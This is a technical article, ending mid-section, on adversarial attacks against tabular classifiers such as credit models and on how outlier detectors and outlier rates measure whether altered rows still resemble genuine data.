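# Outlier rates as a measure of whether adversarial examples stay within the data distribution

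## What does it mean for an adversarial example to stay within the data distribution?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The alteration is called a perturbation. Researchers build adversarial examples to find out how fragile a model is, and an attacker could build them to get a loan or a fraudulent payment approved. Most of the early work was on images. A smaller literature covers tabular data, meaning rows of named columns such as loan applications or patient records. One of its measures is the outlier rate, which is the share of an attack's adversarial examples that an outlier detector flags. An outlier detector scores how much an input differs from some reference data and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Researchers take a low outlier rate as a sign of stealth, reasoning that rows resembling ordinary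 rows will attract no attention. How far that reasoning holds depends on how the attacks change a row and on what "ordinary" means.

### One loan application

*TabAttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks on tabular data by He, Ouyang and colleagues, includes an example from German Credit, a standard collection of loan records. A 64-year-old applicant who rents wants to borrow 2,384 marks over 24 months to buy domestic appliances. The model predicts that the applicant will not default. The prediction changes to default when the term is changed to 31.3 months, the amount to 4,606 marks and the age to 58.6, with housing and purpose left the same.

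Measuring the size of that perturbation requires a common scale for the features. If one unit stands for 70 months, 20,000 marks or 60 years, the three changes are about 0.10, 0.11 and −0.09. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature, ignoring sign, here 0.11. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), here about 0.18. Categories must be converted to numbers before either norm can include them, usually by one-hot encoding, which represents a category as a row of zeros with a single one.

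An attack's budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation it may make, measured in the norm the attack uses. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies, and it usually means little unless the budget is also given. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024), which compares 102 attack implementations on image models, expresses the success rate as a function of ε and counts an attack on an input as successful at ε only if it fooled the model with a perturbation no larger than ε.

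### How the attacks choose their change

Five attacks recur in the tabular studies. All five assume that the attacker has full access to the model, including its gradients, which measure how fast the model's loss (its penalty for being wrong) changes as each feature increases.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It keeps only the sign of each gradient and moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that hurts the model:

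x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label and L the loss. The reasoning starts from a linear model. If it has n features with weights of average magnitude m, this move shifts its score by εmn without changing any feature by more than ε. With enough features, changes that are individually too small to matter add up to a different answer.

The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take the same kind of step many times over, at a smaller size α, and after each step pull any feature that has strayed past the budget back to its limit:

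x(t+1) = Proj[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

BIM starts from the original input, whereas *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts PGD from a random point within the perturbation budget.

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, works differently. It treats the model as linear around the current point and goes by the shortest route to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. If the sign of a score f decides the class, and w is the gradient of f, the step is

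δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

Real models are nonlinear, so DeepFool recomputes the step until the predicted class changes. The original experiments also enlarged the final perturbation by 2%, because the procedure often converges to a point exactly on the decision boundary.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, puts size and success into one quantity and minimises it:

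minimise ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

The term g drops to zero or below once the model makes the intended mistake, and the constant c sets how much weight causing the mistake gets relative to keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that produces a misclassification.

### The norm and the goal are separate choices

Papers on tabular data usually call FGSM, BIM and PGD "l-infinity attacks" and DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner "l2 attacks". As descriptions of how people run these attacks the labels are fair, but they run two differences together. One is the norm. The other is the goal. FGSM, BIM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which raise the model's loss as far as they can within a set budget. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are minimal-perturbation attacks, which seek the smallest change that flips the prediction. (*TabAttackBench* uses the words "bounded" and "unbounded". The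 second is an unlucky name for attacks that tend to make the smaller changes.)

A toy model keeps the two apart. Suppose the lender's score falls by 2 for each unit of loan term and of loan amount, rises by 1 for each unit of age, and stands at 0.3 for the applicant above, with default predicted below zero. The change to the application then depends on both choices:

| | Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Budget of 0.3, spent in full |
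|---|---|---|
| l2 norm | +4.7 months, +1,333 marks, −2 years | +14 months, +4,000 marks, −6 years |
| l-infinity norm | +4.2 months, +1,200 marks, −3.6 years | +21 months, +6,000 marks, −18 years |

The smallest changes under the two norms have nearly the same Euclidean length, 0.100 for l2 and 0.104 for l-infinity. Using the full l-infinity budget of 0.3 increases the length to 0.52. The increase depends on the budget, and 0.3 is five times what this applicant requires, but published work has used that figure. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) gave FGSM and PGD an l-infinity budget of 0.3 and compared them with minimal l2 attacks.

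Attacks exist for every cell of the table. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD with an l2 budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give an l-infinity version of DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner give one of their own attack. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) presents a single minimal-perturbation attack that works under either norm and two others. A fixed-budget attack can also be converted into a minimal-perturbation attack. Cinà and colleagues run a fixed-budget attack at a small ε, double ε until the attack succeeds, and then use binary search to narrow down the smallest budget that works.

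The five attacks in He and colleagues' *TabAttackBench* either work within a fixed l-infinity budget or look for the smallest perturbation in l2. Any gap between the two groups could come from the norm, the goal, or both. Image research has the same problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations were on average about one fifth as long as FGSM's in Euclidean length, even when FGSM had the smallest budget that fooled the model on 90% of the images. These two attacks also differ in both norm and goal, and FGSM had to use the same budget for every image, easy or hard.

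### Why a table needs its own test of stealth

For images, a small perturbation norm is a reasonable proxy for a change people won't notice, although Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric perfectly measures what people perceive as similar. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the classification of an ImageNet photograph with a perturbation of ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

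The assumption that a small change keeps an example within the data distribution is much harder to defend for tables than for images. He et al. illustrate this with two FGSM attacks, one on a photograph of a sleeping koala and one on a diabetes record. The original and altered photographs look identical, but the changed numbers in the record are visible. Columns also aren't interchangeable in the way pixels are, since changing age by a tenth of a unit is different from changing a loan amount by a tenth of a unit.

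*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) comes close to saying the opposite, arguing that most people can tell whether an image looks altered, whereas a table is less readable and takes expert knowledge to judge. The disagreement mostly disappears once we specify what the inspector can see. Anyone can spot a changed number by comparing the original record with the altered one, but a loan officer sees only the application that arrived, and an age of 58 instead of the true 64 doesn't by itself reveal a change. The officer can still check whether the application is believable, given what other applications look like.

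Ballet and colleagues made an early attempt to define imperceptibility for tables along these lines. In their scenario, a bank customer falsifies an application that the model would otherwise reject. An expert will check some entries, such as salary, more carefully than others, such as the number of pets, so a stealthy attacker should alter the less important ones. To measure perceptibility, they multiply each feature's change by that feature's importance and take the norm of the result. They use the feature's correlation with the outcome as a proxy for the expert's judgement of importance. Their attack, LowProFool, minimises this weighted norm and keeps each feature between its lowest and highest values in the data.

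On four credit datasets, LowProFool fooled the model about 95% of the time, except for one result of 86%. Its perturbations were on average 1.7 times as long as DeepFool's, but smaller by the weighted measure, which reflects what an expert would check. Which attack is stealthier therefore depends on how stealth is defined. The weighted norm also doesn't measure whether the finished row resembles other rows. Ballet and colleagues did compare the perturbations with the distance from each original to its nearest neighbour in the data. On three of the datasets, the perturbations were shorter than that distance, by about 60% on average. On the Australian Credit data, the weighted perturbation was four times the weighted distance.

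He and colleagues later split imperceptibility into seven properties. The right-hand column below applies them to the altered German Credit application.

| Property | What the altered row should satisfy | The loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | It lies a short distance from the original | l2 distance of about 0.18 |
| Sparsity | Few features differ from the original | Three differ |
| Deviation | It resembles the bulk of the original data | Depends on the other rows |
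| Sensitivity | Features with a narrow spread barely move | Depends on each feature's spread |
| Immutability | Features that ought to stay fixed do so | Fails: the age changed |
| Feasibility | Every value is within practical limits | Passes |
| Feature interdependency | Related features still fit together | Doubtful: nearly twice the money, still for domestic appliances |

Proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity have formulas, while He et al. judge the other three properties by looking at individual cases. The outlier rate directly measures only deviation. People use words like "realistic" loosely. For example, *TabAttackBench* describes the changes to the application as minor and realistic, although the amount almost doubles and the age changes too, which is one of the features that the 2024 paper says an attacker should not touch.

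### Three senses of "within the distribution"

"Resembles the original data" is still vague, and researchers mean at least three things by it.

The weakest requirement is that the row is possible, meaning that it lies within the distribution's support, the set of values that can occur. An applicant aged 200 is outside the support, which is the example He and colleagues use for feasibility. Ballet and colleagues include the same requirement in their definition of an attack, where the altered row must belong to a set of valid, coherent samples.

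In a stricter sense, a row stays within the data distribution only if it is not rare. This depends on density, which is how much of the data lies nearby. A 20-year-old who borrows 18,000 marks breaks no rule, but a lender may have few such customers. Goodfellow and colleagues were referring to density when they described adversarial examples as exposing a model at points that do not have high probability in the data distribution.

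In the last sense, a row is within the distribution if it lies on the data manifold, the lower-dimensional surface near which real data are supposed to lie. If we add a monthly repayment column to the loan table and ignore interest, the repayment is the amount divided by the term. Only two of these three columns can vary freely, so genuine rows form a surface in three-dimensional space. The original application, for 2,384 marks over 24 months, has a repayment of about 99 marks. Suppose an attack raises the amount to 4,606 and the term to 31.3 months but leaves the repayment at 99. Each value is common enough on its own, but the row is off the surface because the repayment should be about 147. A loan of 18,000 marks over 60 months at 300 a month is on the surface but may still be very unusual.

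Few columns in a real table obey an exact equation like this one. Age and income, for example, are only loosely related, and loose relations blur the surface into a region where data are merely more common, so "on the manifold" and "not rare" become hard to tell apart. The literature therefore uses the terms inconsistently. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) designs its attack around the manifold. A generative model learns a compressed representation of the rows, and the attack perturbs that representation instead of the row itself. The paper then evaluates the results by outlier rates and by the proportion of adversarial examples that stay "statistically indistinguishable from the input distribution". An outlier detector with a distance and a threshold comes closest to testing density. It can flag the genuine 18,000-mark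 loan because it is unusual and, depending on how it handles relations between columns, pass the application whose repayment does not satisfy the equation.

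## How is an outlier rate computed?

He and colleagues base their outlier rates on the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for each feature's spread and the correlations between features. The standard calculation has four steps.

1. Take some reference data, such as the training rows, and compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ. The matrix holds the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere.
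2. For each adversarial example x′, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean: D²(x′) = (x′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − μ).
3. Compare D² with a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of features. Flag the example if D² is larger.
4. Report the share of adversarial examples flagged.

Suppose a table has two features, loan amount and monthly repayment, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. For a row with values a and b, the formula becomes

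D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

The 95% threshold for two features is 5.99. A row at (1.5, 1.5), with a large loan and a large repayment, scores 2.4 and passes. A row at (1.5, −1.5), with a large loan and a small repayment, scores 45, so the detector flags it. Both rows are 2.12 from the mean in Euclidean distance, and each value is an unremarkable 1.5 standard deviations from average, so only the combination of values makes the second row an outlier.

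Changing a feature's units doesn't change the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², because the covariance matrix changes along with the data. *TabAttackBench* rescales numerical features to run from 0 to 1. This affects how large a change a budget of 0.3 allows, but not the D² of a given row.

### Where the threshold comes from

The chi-squared threshold follows from an assumption about the reference data. If the rows are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, then the transformation

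z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

turns each row into d independent standard normal numbers. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of their squares, z₁² + … + z_d², and the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom is by definition the distribution of such a sum. Exactly 5% of ordinary rows therefore score above the 95% quantile.

Each feature adds 1 to the average score, so the threshold has to increase with the number of features, from 5.99 for two features to 43.8 for 30.

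The argument requires Gaussian data, a mean and covariance that are known rather than estimated, and a distance measured from the mean. Not all published formulas use this distance.

### Distance from the mean, or from the original row?

Outlier detection software normally measures how far a point is from the centre of the data. Seldon's *Mahalanobis Distance*, the documentation for a detector that checks tabular data as requests arrive, describes the outlier score as a distance from the centre of the features' distribution. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* likewise defines the Mahalanobis distance as the distance between a point and a distribution, rather than between two points.

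Several formulas in the adversarial literature instead use the distance between the adversarial example and its own original. Its square, the displacement score, is

(x′ − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − x)

The formulas also differ in what they compare the distance with.

| Formula | Distance | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 2024 study | From the original | None; the study reports average distances |
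| He and colleagues, *TabAttackBench* preprint | From the original | Square root of the chi-squared quantile |
| He and colleagues, journal version, definition of an outlier | From the mean, squared | Chi-squared quantile |
| He and colleagues, journal version, outlier rate | From the original, squared | Chi-squared quantile |
| He and colleagues, 2025 on-manifold paper | From the mean, in latent space, not squared | Chi-squared quantile, without the square root |

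The preprint's text describes an outlier as a point unusually far from the centre of the distribution, but its formula contains no centre. The journal version, published in *Expert Systems with Applications* in 2026, corrects this definition but leaves the original row in the formula for the rate. The missing square in the 2025 paper looks like a notation error. Taken literally, it would make the detector very lenient, because with eight latent dimensions a point's distance would have to exceed 15.5 instead of 3.9 to count as an outlier.

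These differences can change whether a row counts as an outlier. With the same two features as before, suppose an attack turns an ordinary small loan into an ordinary large one by moving its row from (−1.5, −1.5) to (1.5, 1.5). The displacement score is 9.5, well over the threshold, but both points score only 2.4 when measured from the mean. If an attack instead moves a row from (1.5, 0.55) to (1.6, 0.45), the displacement score is only 0.2, but the score from the mean rises from 5.6 to 7.7 and crosses the threshold.

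Writing δ for the perturbation shows where the disagreement comes from:

D²(x′) = D²(x) + δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ + 2 (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

The displacement score is only the middle term. It leaves out how unusual the original row was and whether the perturbation moved it away from the centre or towards it.

The chi-squared threshold is also unjustified for displacements. The difference between two unrelated rows has twice the covariance of a single row, so the average displacement score between two ordinary Gaussian rows is 2d rather than d. The share of such pairs that would exceed the 95% threshold is 22% with two features and 86% with 30. An unaltered row has a displacement of zero, so this version of the rate is always 0% on clean data and provides no baseline.

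When FGSM attacks a two-class logistic regression, the outlier rate can only be 0% or 100%, unless some values hit the edge of their permitted range. The gradient has the same signs for every row in one class, and all of them are reversed for the other class, so FGSM gives every row the same displacement, forwards or backwards. All the rows therefore have the same displacement score. If the attack pushes our two correlated features in opposite directions, the rate is 0% at a budget of 0.54 standard deviations and 100% at 0.55.

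A displacement score measures perturbation size, giving more weight to changes that go against the correlations in the data. It also bounds how much a row's unsquared distance from the mean can change, which is at most the unsquared displacement. The score is therefore a refined measure of proximity, and it doesn't test whether the finished row resembles the data.

It is unclear from the formulas which version produced the published *TabAttackBench* rates. The README for He and colleagues' public code lists a notebook for evaluating results and a folder of stored adversarial examples, but it gives no formula for the outlier rate. Other researchers could compute the rate both ways from the stored examples and the training data.

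The code for the 2024 study by He and colleagues may not match the printed formulas. For FGSM against logistic regression on Diabetes, a medical dataset with eight numerical features, the study reports a sensitivity of 1.69 and an average Mahalanobis distance of 0.14. By the printed definition, sensitivity is the sum of each feature's change divided by its standard deviation, so the average feature moved by 0.21 standard deviations. A displacement's Mahalanobis distance can't be smaller than the largest number of standard deviations by which any single feature moved, so the average distance should be at least 0.21. If both measures used the spread of the same data, the code must have computed at least one of them differently from its printed formula.

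### Skewed data, clusters and rare categories

Measuring from the mean removes the problem of displacement, but it doesn't make the data Gaussian. The clean outlier rate, which is the share of unaltered test inputs that the same detector flags at the same threshold, can be used to check this assumption. If the data were Gaussian, the clean rate would be 5% at the 95% threshold, but on real tabular data it may be far from 5%.

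Skew alone can lower the outlier rate. If a single feature is an amount of money whose logarithm is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, a few very large values inflate the variance so much that the detector flags only 0.9% of ordinary rows.

A detector can also fit the data poorly when its clean rate is near 5%. If a feature follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the detector flags 5.2% of ordinary rows, but all of them have high values. The lowest possible value, zero, scores 1 against a threshold of 3.84, so an attack could lower this feature to zero without being flagged.

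Clusters cause a different failure. Suppose half the rows lie around −3 and half around 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each cluster. The overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is about 3, so the detector flags almost nothing below 5.96 in absolute value, and the clean outlier rate is practically zero. A row at exactly 0 gets the best possible score, even though it is six standard deviations from the centre of either cluster. If the clusters correspond to the two classes, the decision boundary probably runs through this gap, and a minimal-perturbation attack will leave its adversarial examples there.

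Rare categories push the clean rate up. If a share p of rows belongs to a category, its one-hot column has mean p and variance p(1 − p). A genuine row in that category has a squared Mahalanobis distance of at least

(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)) = (1 − p) / p

whatever its other values are. Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, has 105 columns after one-hot encoding in *TabAttackBench*, which gives a 95% threshold of about 130. A person in a category that contains one row in 200 scores at least 199, so the detector flags that person before any attack takes place. An attack that changes the person's working hours by a few minutes would then have an "outlier" added to its rate.

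### Estimating the covariance from too few rows

Real detectors also have to estimate μ and Σ. With few rows, the estimated covariance matrix understates the variance in some directions, and inverting it inflates distances along those directions.

For Gaussian data the size of the effect is known exactly. If the estimates come from n rows, the squared distance of a new row follows

D² ~ [d(n² − 1) / (n(n − d))] · F(d, n − d)

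where F is the F distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the estimated covariance. As n grows, this approaches the chi-squared distribution. With 30 features and a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the detector would actually flag about 80% of new ordinary rows if the estimates came from 60 rows, 46% with 100 rows and 7% with 1,000.

The BreastCancer dataset in *TabAttackBench* has 30 features and 398 training rows. Even if those features were Gaussian, estimating the covariance matrix from the training rows would lead to a clean outlier rate of about 11%. An attack with an outlier rate of 11% would then produce outliers no more often than clean data does.

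The clean rate has to be measured on rows that were not used in the estimates, because testing the detector on its own reference data would make the rate look too low. The rows used to compute the covariance always have an average squared distance of d(n − 1)/n, slightly below d. New rows have a higher average, about 32.6 in the BreastCancer case compared with 29.9 for the training rows.

### One-hot columns have no ordinary inverse

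One-hot encoding causes a more basic problem, which remains no matter how many rows there are. The columns for one categorical feature sum to 1 in every row, so their sum has no variance. The covariance matrix is therefore singular (it has no inverse), and the formula for D² can't be applied as written. In Adult, eight categorical features become 99 columns, at least eight of which are redundant.

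Software can avoid the problem by dropping one column from each category, using a pseudo-inverse (which inverts the matrix only in the directions where the data vary), or adding a small number to every diagonal entry to make the matrix invertible. These methods give the same or nearly the same scores for genuine rows, but may give different scores for adversarial examples, because an attack that treats one-hot columns as ordinary numbers can produce rows where those columns no longer sum to 1.

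For example, a housing feature might have two equally common categories, rent and own, with a tenant encoded as (1, 0). An attack adds 0.1 to both columns, giving (1.1, 0.1).

| Method | Score of the original (1, 0) | Score of the altered row (1.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the "own" column | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Drop the "rent" column | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Pseudo-inverse | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add 0.01 to the diagonal | 0.98 | 2.98 |
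| Add 0.001 to the diagonal | 1.00 | 21.0 |

The altered row is impossible, since nobody can be 110% a tenant and 10% an owner. A detector that uses the pseudo-inverse misses it, because the pseudo-inverse gives no weight to the direction in which the attack moved the row. Adding 0.001 to the diagonal makes the same movement count as very large, so the detector flags the row. With 0.01, the row would pass. Whether the detector catches the attack therefore depends on a setting that most people would regard as a numerical detail.

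This could also distort comparisons between attacks. In *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues found that PGD changed around half of the one-hot columns when attacking neural networks, while the other attacks changed almost none. PGD's outlier rate would then depend much more on the method of inversion than the other attacks' rates would, unless the researchers first rounded each altered row to a valid category.

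The number of degrees of freedom needs adjusting too. Adult's 105 columns contain eight redundancies, so they have at most 97 independent directions. The 95% threshold for 97 degrees of freedom is 121. Using 105 raises the threshold to 130 and makes the detector more lenient than intended.

The detector can also avoid one-hot columns. An earlier version of Alibi Detect, the software library that contains Seldon's detector, computes distances between categories and uses them to place each category on a numerical scale. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance using a chosen number of principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. This gives a usable covariance matrix, but the outlier rate depends on how the software defines the distance between "rent" and "own" and on how many components the user keeps.

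### Reading the rate beside the clean rate

To interpret an attack's outlier rate, readers also need the clean outlier rate, which is the share of the same rows that the detector flags before the attack. Suppose the outlier rate after an attack is 12%. If the clean rate is 11%, the perturbations have barely changed the number of flagged rows. If the clean rate is 1%, the attack has made that number twelve times as large.

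The outlier rates before and after the attack should be computed on the same rows, because attacks are often run on a selection of the data, such as the rows that the model classified correctly. Even then, the two totals don't show how many rows changed status. If the detector flags 110 of 1,000 rows before the attack and 120 after it, the attack may have pushed ten ordinary rows over the threshold, or it may have pushed 60 over and brought 50 unusual rows back under. The share of previously unflagged rows that the detector flags after the attack would distinguish these cases.

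A misleading outlier rate can also distort measures that include it. In the journal version of *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues combine the outlier rate with the sparsity rate, the l2 distance and the sensitivity in an Imperceptibility Score. They rescale the distance and the sensitivity to lie between 0 and 1 and take the harmonic mean of all four components. Each component increases as an attack becomes more visible, so a low score should indicate stealth. But one very small component makes the harmonic mean small, even if the others are large. If an attack changes every feature and scores 0.9 on both distance and sensitivity, an outlier rate of 50% gives a combined score of 0.77, while an outlier rate of 1% gives 0.04. A detector that flags almost nothing, as in the example with two clusters, could therefore give a very conspicuous attack a nearly perfect score.

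If the clean rate is too high or too low, the researcher can choose the threshold from data instead of from the chi-squared distribution. The researcher scores ordinary rows that weren't used to estimate the mean or covariance, then sets the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a study of attacks on image classifiers, calibrates its Mahalanobis detector this way on held-out data, with a 5% false alarm rate. The method doesn't require Gaussian data, and it accounts for the average effect of estimating the covariance.

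Calibration requires enough held-out rows. BreastCancer has 57 validation rows in *TabAttackBench*, so the three highest scores would largely determine the threshold. Calibration also can't change how the detector ranks rows. In the example with two clusters, a row in the empty gap still has a distance of zero and passes at any threshold.

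## Which other detectors can score adversarial examples, and do they agree?

Mahalanobis distance is only one way to get an outlier rate. Other detectors make different assumptions about the data and have different blind spots.

### Distances, trees and densities

The simplest alternative is the distance from an input to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference data. In the earlier example with one cluster around −3 and another around 3, a row at 0 gets a perfect Mahalanobis score, but a nearest-neighbour detector flags it because no other row is close.

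A single threshold may not suit the whole table, though. Suppose a lender's student loans differ from one another by about 10 marks and its business loans by about 1,000. A threshold loose enough to accept ordinary business loans would also accept an altered row 200 marks from the nearest student loan. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing a row's distance from its neighbours with the neighbours' distances from their own neighbours. The altered row scores about 20 (200 divided by 10), while ordinary rows in both groups score about 1.

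Both scores depend on how the features are scaled. If numerical features run from 0 to 1 and one-hot columns represent the categories, changing one category moves a row by √2, farther than changing a number from 0 to 1 does. A row's nearest neighbours are then mostly rows with the same categories, and changes to its numbers have little effect.

An isolation forest uses random trees instead of distances. Each split picks a random feature and a random value between that feature's current minimum and maximum, and the splitting continues until rows are alone. Unusual rows tend to end up alone sooner. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022), which applies a forest trained only on unaltered examples to the detection of adversarial ones, gives the standard score:

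s = 2^(−h/c(n)), where c(n) = 2[ln(n − 1) + 0.577] − 2(n − 1)/n

Here h is the average number of splits the input passes through, and n is the number of rows used to build each tree. With 256 rows, c is about 10.2. An input isolated after five splits scores 0.71, and one isolated after 14 splits scores 0.39.

The forest's score stops rising at the edge of the training data. If the largest loan in the training rows is 20,000 marks, every split on that feature lies below 20,000, so an application for two million marks follows the same path as an otherwise identical one for 20,000. Each split also uses only one feature, which makes the forest less sensitive to two ordinary values that rarely occur together.

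Kernel density estimation adds up a contribution from every reference row, with nearer rows contributing more:

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / σ²)

A low total marks an outlier. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly the contributions fade with distance. When σ is very small, the nearest row supplies nearly the whole sum, so points rank almost as they do by nearest-neighbour distance. When σ is very large, the ranking approaches the one given by Euclidean distance from the mean. In the example with two clusters, the density at 0, in the empty gap, is about 1/200 of the density at a cluster's centre when σ is 1. When σ is above about 3.8, the gap has the higher density.

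### Reconstruction error and likelihood

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. After training on ordinary rows it should rebuild similar rows well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an outlier. The error measures distance from the surface the network has learned, which makes it the closest of these scores to a test of whether a row is on the data manifold. It largely ignores where on the surface the row lies. The two features used earlier, loan amount and monthly repayment with a correlation of 0.9, make the difference clear if a linear autoencoder compresses them into one number:

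| Row | Squared reconstruction error | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 2.4 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 4.5 | 45 |
| (10, 10) | 0 | 105 |

The last row is a loan ten standard deviations above the average, and the autoencoder rebuilds it perfectly. The score relies on unfamiliar rows being rebuilt badly, but even nonlinear autoencoders, which can follow curved surfaces, aren't guaranteed to do that.

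Another score is −log p(x), where p(x) is the likelihood that a generative model assigns to the input x. If the model is a single Gaussian, this score equals D²/2 plus a constant, where D is the Mahalanobis distance, so the Mahalanobis detector is a likelihood detector that uses a Gaussian model. Deep generative models are far more flexible than a Gaussian.

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) describes two ways to detect adversarial examples using likelihood. One rejects an input if −log p(x) is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above its training average. The other uses the joint likelihood of the input and the label the classifier gave it. If a classifier labels an altered photograph of a cat as a dog, the photograph may be likely on its own but very unlikely in combination with that label.

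### Groups of inputs

Most of these scores reached the adversarial literature through images, around 2017. One of the first studies, however, tested whole groups of inputs. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, since otherwise the classifier would get them right. (This proves less than it seems to, because classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary inputs.)

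They used a two-sample test, which estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if two groups of inputs came from the same distribution. Their main measure of difference was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest gap between the two groups' average outputs under any function in a chosen family. On handwritten digits, Android malware and medical microRNA data, the test could confidently detect groups of 50 adversarial inputs, though the sizes needed ranged from 10 to 100.

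A group test can detect a change that hardly affects an outlier rate. Suppose an attack shifts one standard normal feature upwards by 0.2 standard deviations in 500 rows. A detector that flags 5% of ordinary rows will flag about 5.5% of the altered ones. But the feature's average over the 500 rows will be about 4.5 standard errors too high, which is very unlikely to be chance. As Grosse and colleagues acknowledged, the test can't identify which inputs someone altered, and the defender has to collect enough inputs before running it.

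The MMD test soon failed against a stronger attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner used their own attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. MMD could not distinguish adversarial images from clean ones, even with groups of 10,000 images. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant changes to detect adversarial examples.

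Gao, Liu and colleagues made such modifications in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020). They replaced the simple Gaussian kernel, which defines the family of functions, with one that a neural network learns, chosen to maximise the test's power. They also allowed for adversarial examples that aren't independent of one another. With these changes, the test did separate natural from adversarial data. The earlier failure therefore came from the test and wasn't evidence that the two distributions were the same. Researchers are still developing tests of this kind, including *USAD* (2026).

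### Single images, scored inside the classifier

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, scored images one at a time with kernel density. They computed it from the activations in the classifier's last hidden layer, where they expected the classes to be easier to separate than in raw pixels. They compared each image only with training images of its predicted class, so an image classified as a 7 should have activations similar to those of other 7s.

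In their experiment with BIM on handwritten digits, the density for the correct class fell as the attack proceeded, and the density for the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed near the point where the prediction changed. Continuing the attack past that point made the image look more normal for its new class by this score. By an input-space distance, it would usually look less normal, since the perturbation keeps growing.

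Feinman and colleagues expected the density score to fail when an adversarial example lands very near the wrong class's data, so they added a second score. They ran the network 50 times with random units switched off and measured how much its outputs varied. A logistic regression on both scores reached a ROC-AUC of 92.6% on handwritten digits and between 85% and 93% across the datasets. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen non-adversarial one, so random guessing gives 50%. The non-adversarial images included some with random noise, so the detector had to do more than pick out noisy images.

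Density was less useful than uncertainty in at least one later setting. *APRICOT* (2019) adapted both scores to object detectors fooled by adversarial patches in physical scenes, and combining them worked only marginally better than using uncertainty alone.

Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, moved Mahalanobis distance into the hidden layers. They fitted one mean μ_c per class and one shared covariance matrix Σ to the activations f(x), and measured the distance to the closest class:

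M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

A logistic regression then combines the distances from several layers. Using a separate mean for each class avoids the problem of the empty gap between two clusters, as long as the clusters correspond to classes. The score still depends on the classifier, because if a layer's output doesn't depend on some feature, an impossible value of that feature doesn't change the distance at that layer.

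In more recent tests on foreign images, meaning images from a different dataset, this detector's performance varied a great deal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) reports that a hidden-layer Mahalanobis detector had an average ROC-AUC of 89.7% when the ordinary data were CIFAR-10 and 68.5% when they were CIFAR-100. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 82.9% on CIFAR-100.

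The version that combines layers varies even more. *RankOOD* (2025) measured how often this version confuses other images with CIFAR-10 at a threshold set for 95% recall. The error rate was 1.3% for handwritten digits and 91.9% for the photographs in CIFAR-100. Adversarial images are closer to their originals than digits are to photographs, so good results on very different data are weak evidence that a detector will find adversarial images.

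### Why a high likelihood can mislead

Song and colleagues (2018), in *PixelDefend*, used a generative model of images as the detector. They converted each image's likelihood into a p-value by ranking it among the training images:

p = (1 + number of training images with likelihood no higher than the new image's) / (1 + number of training images)

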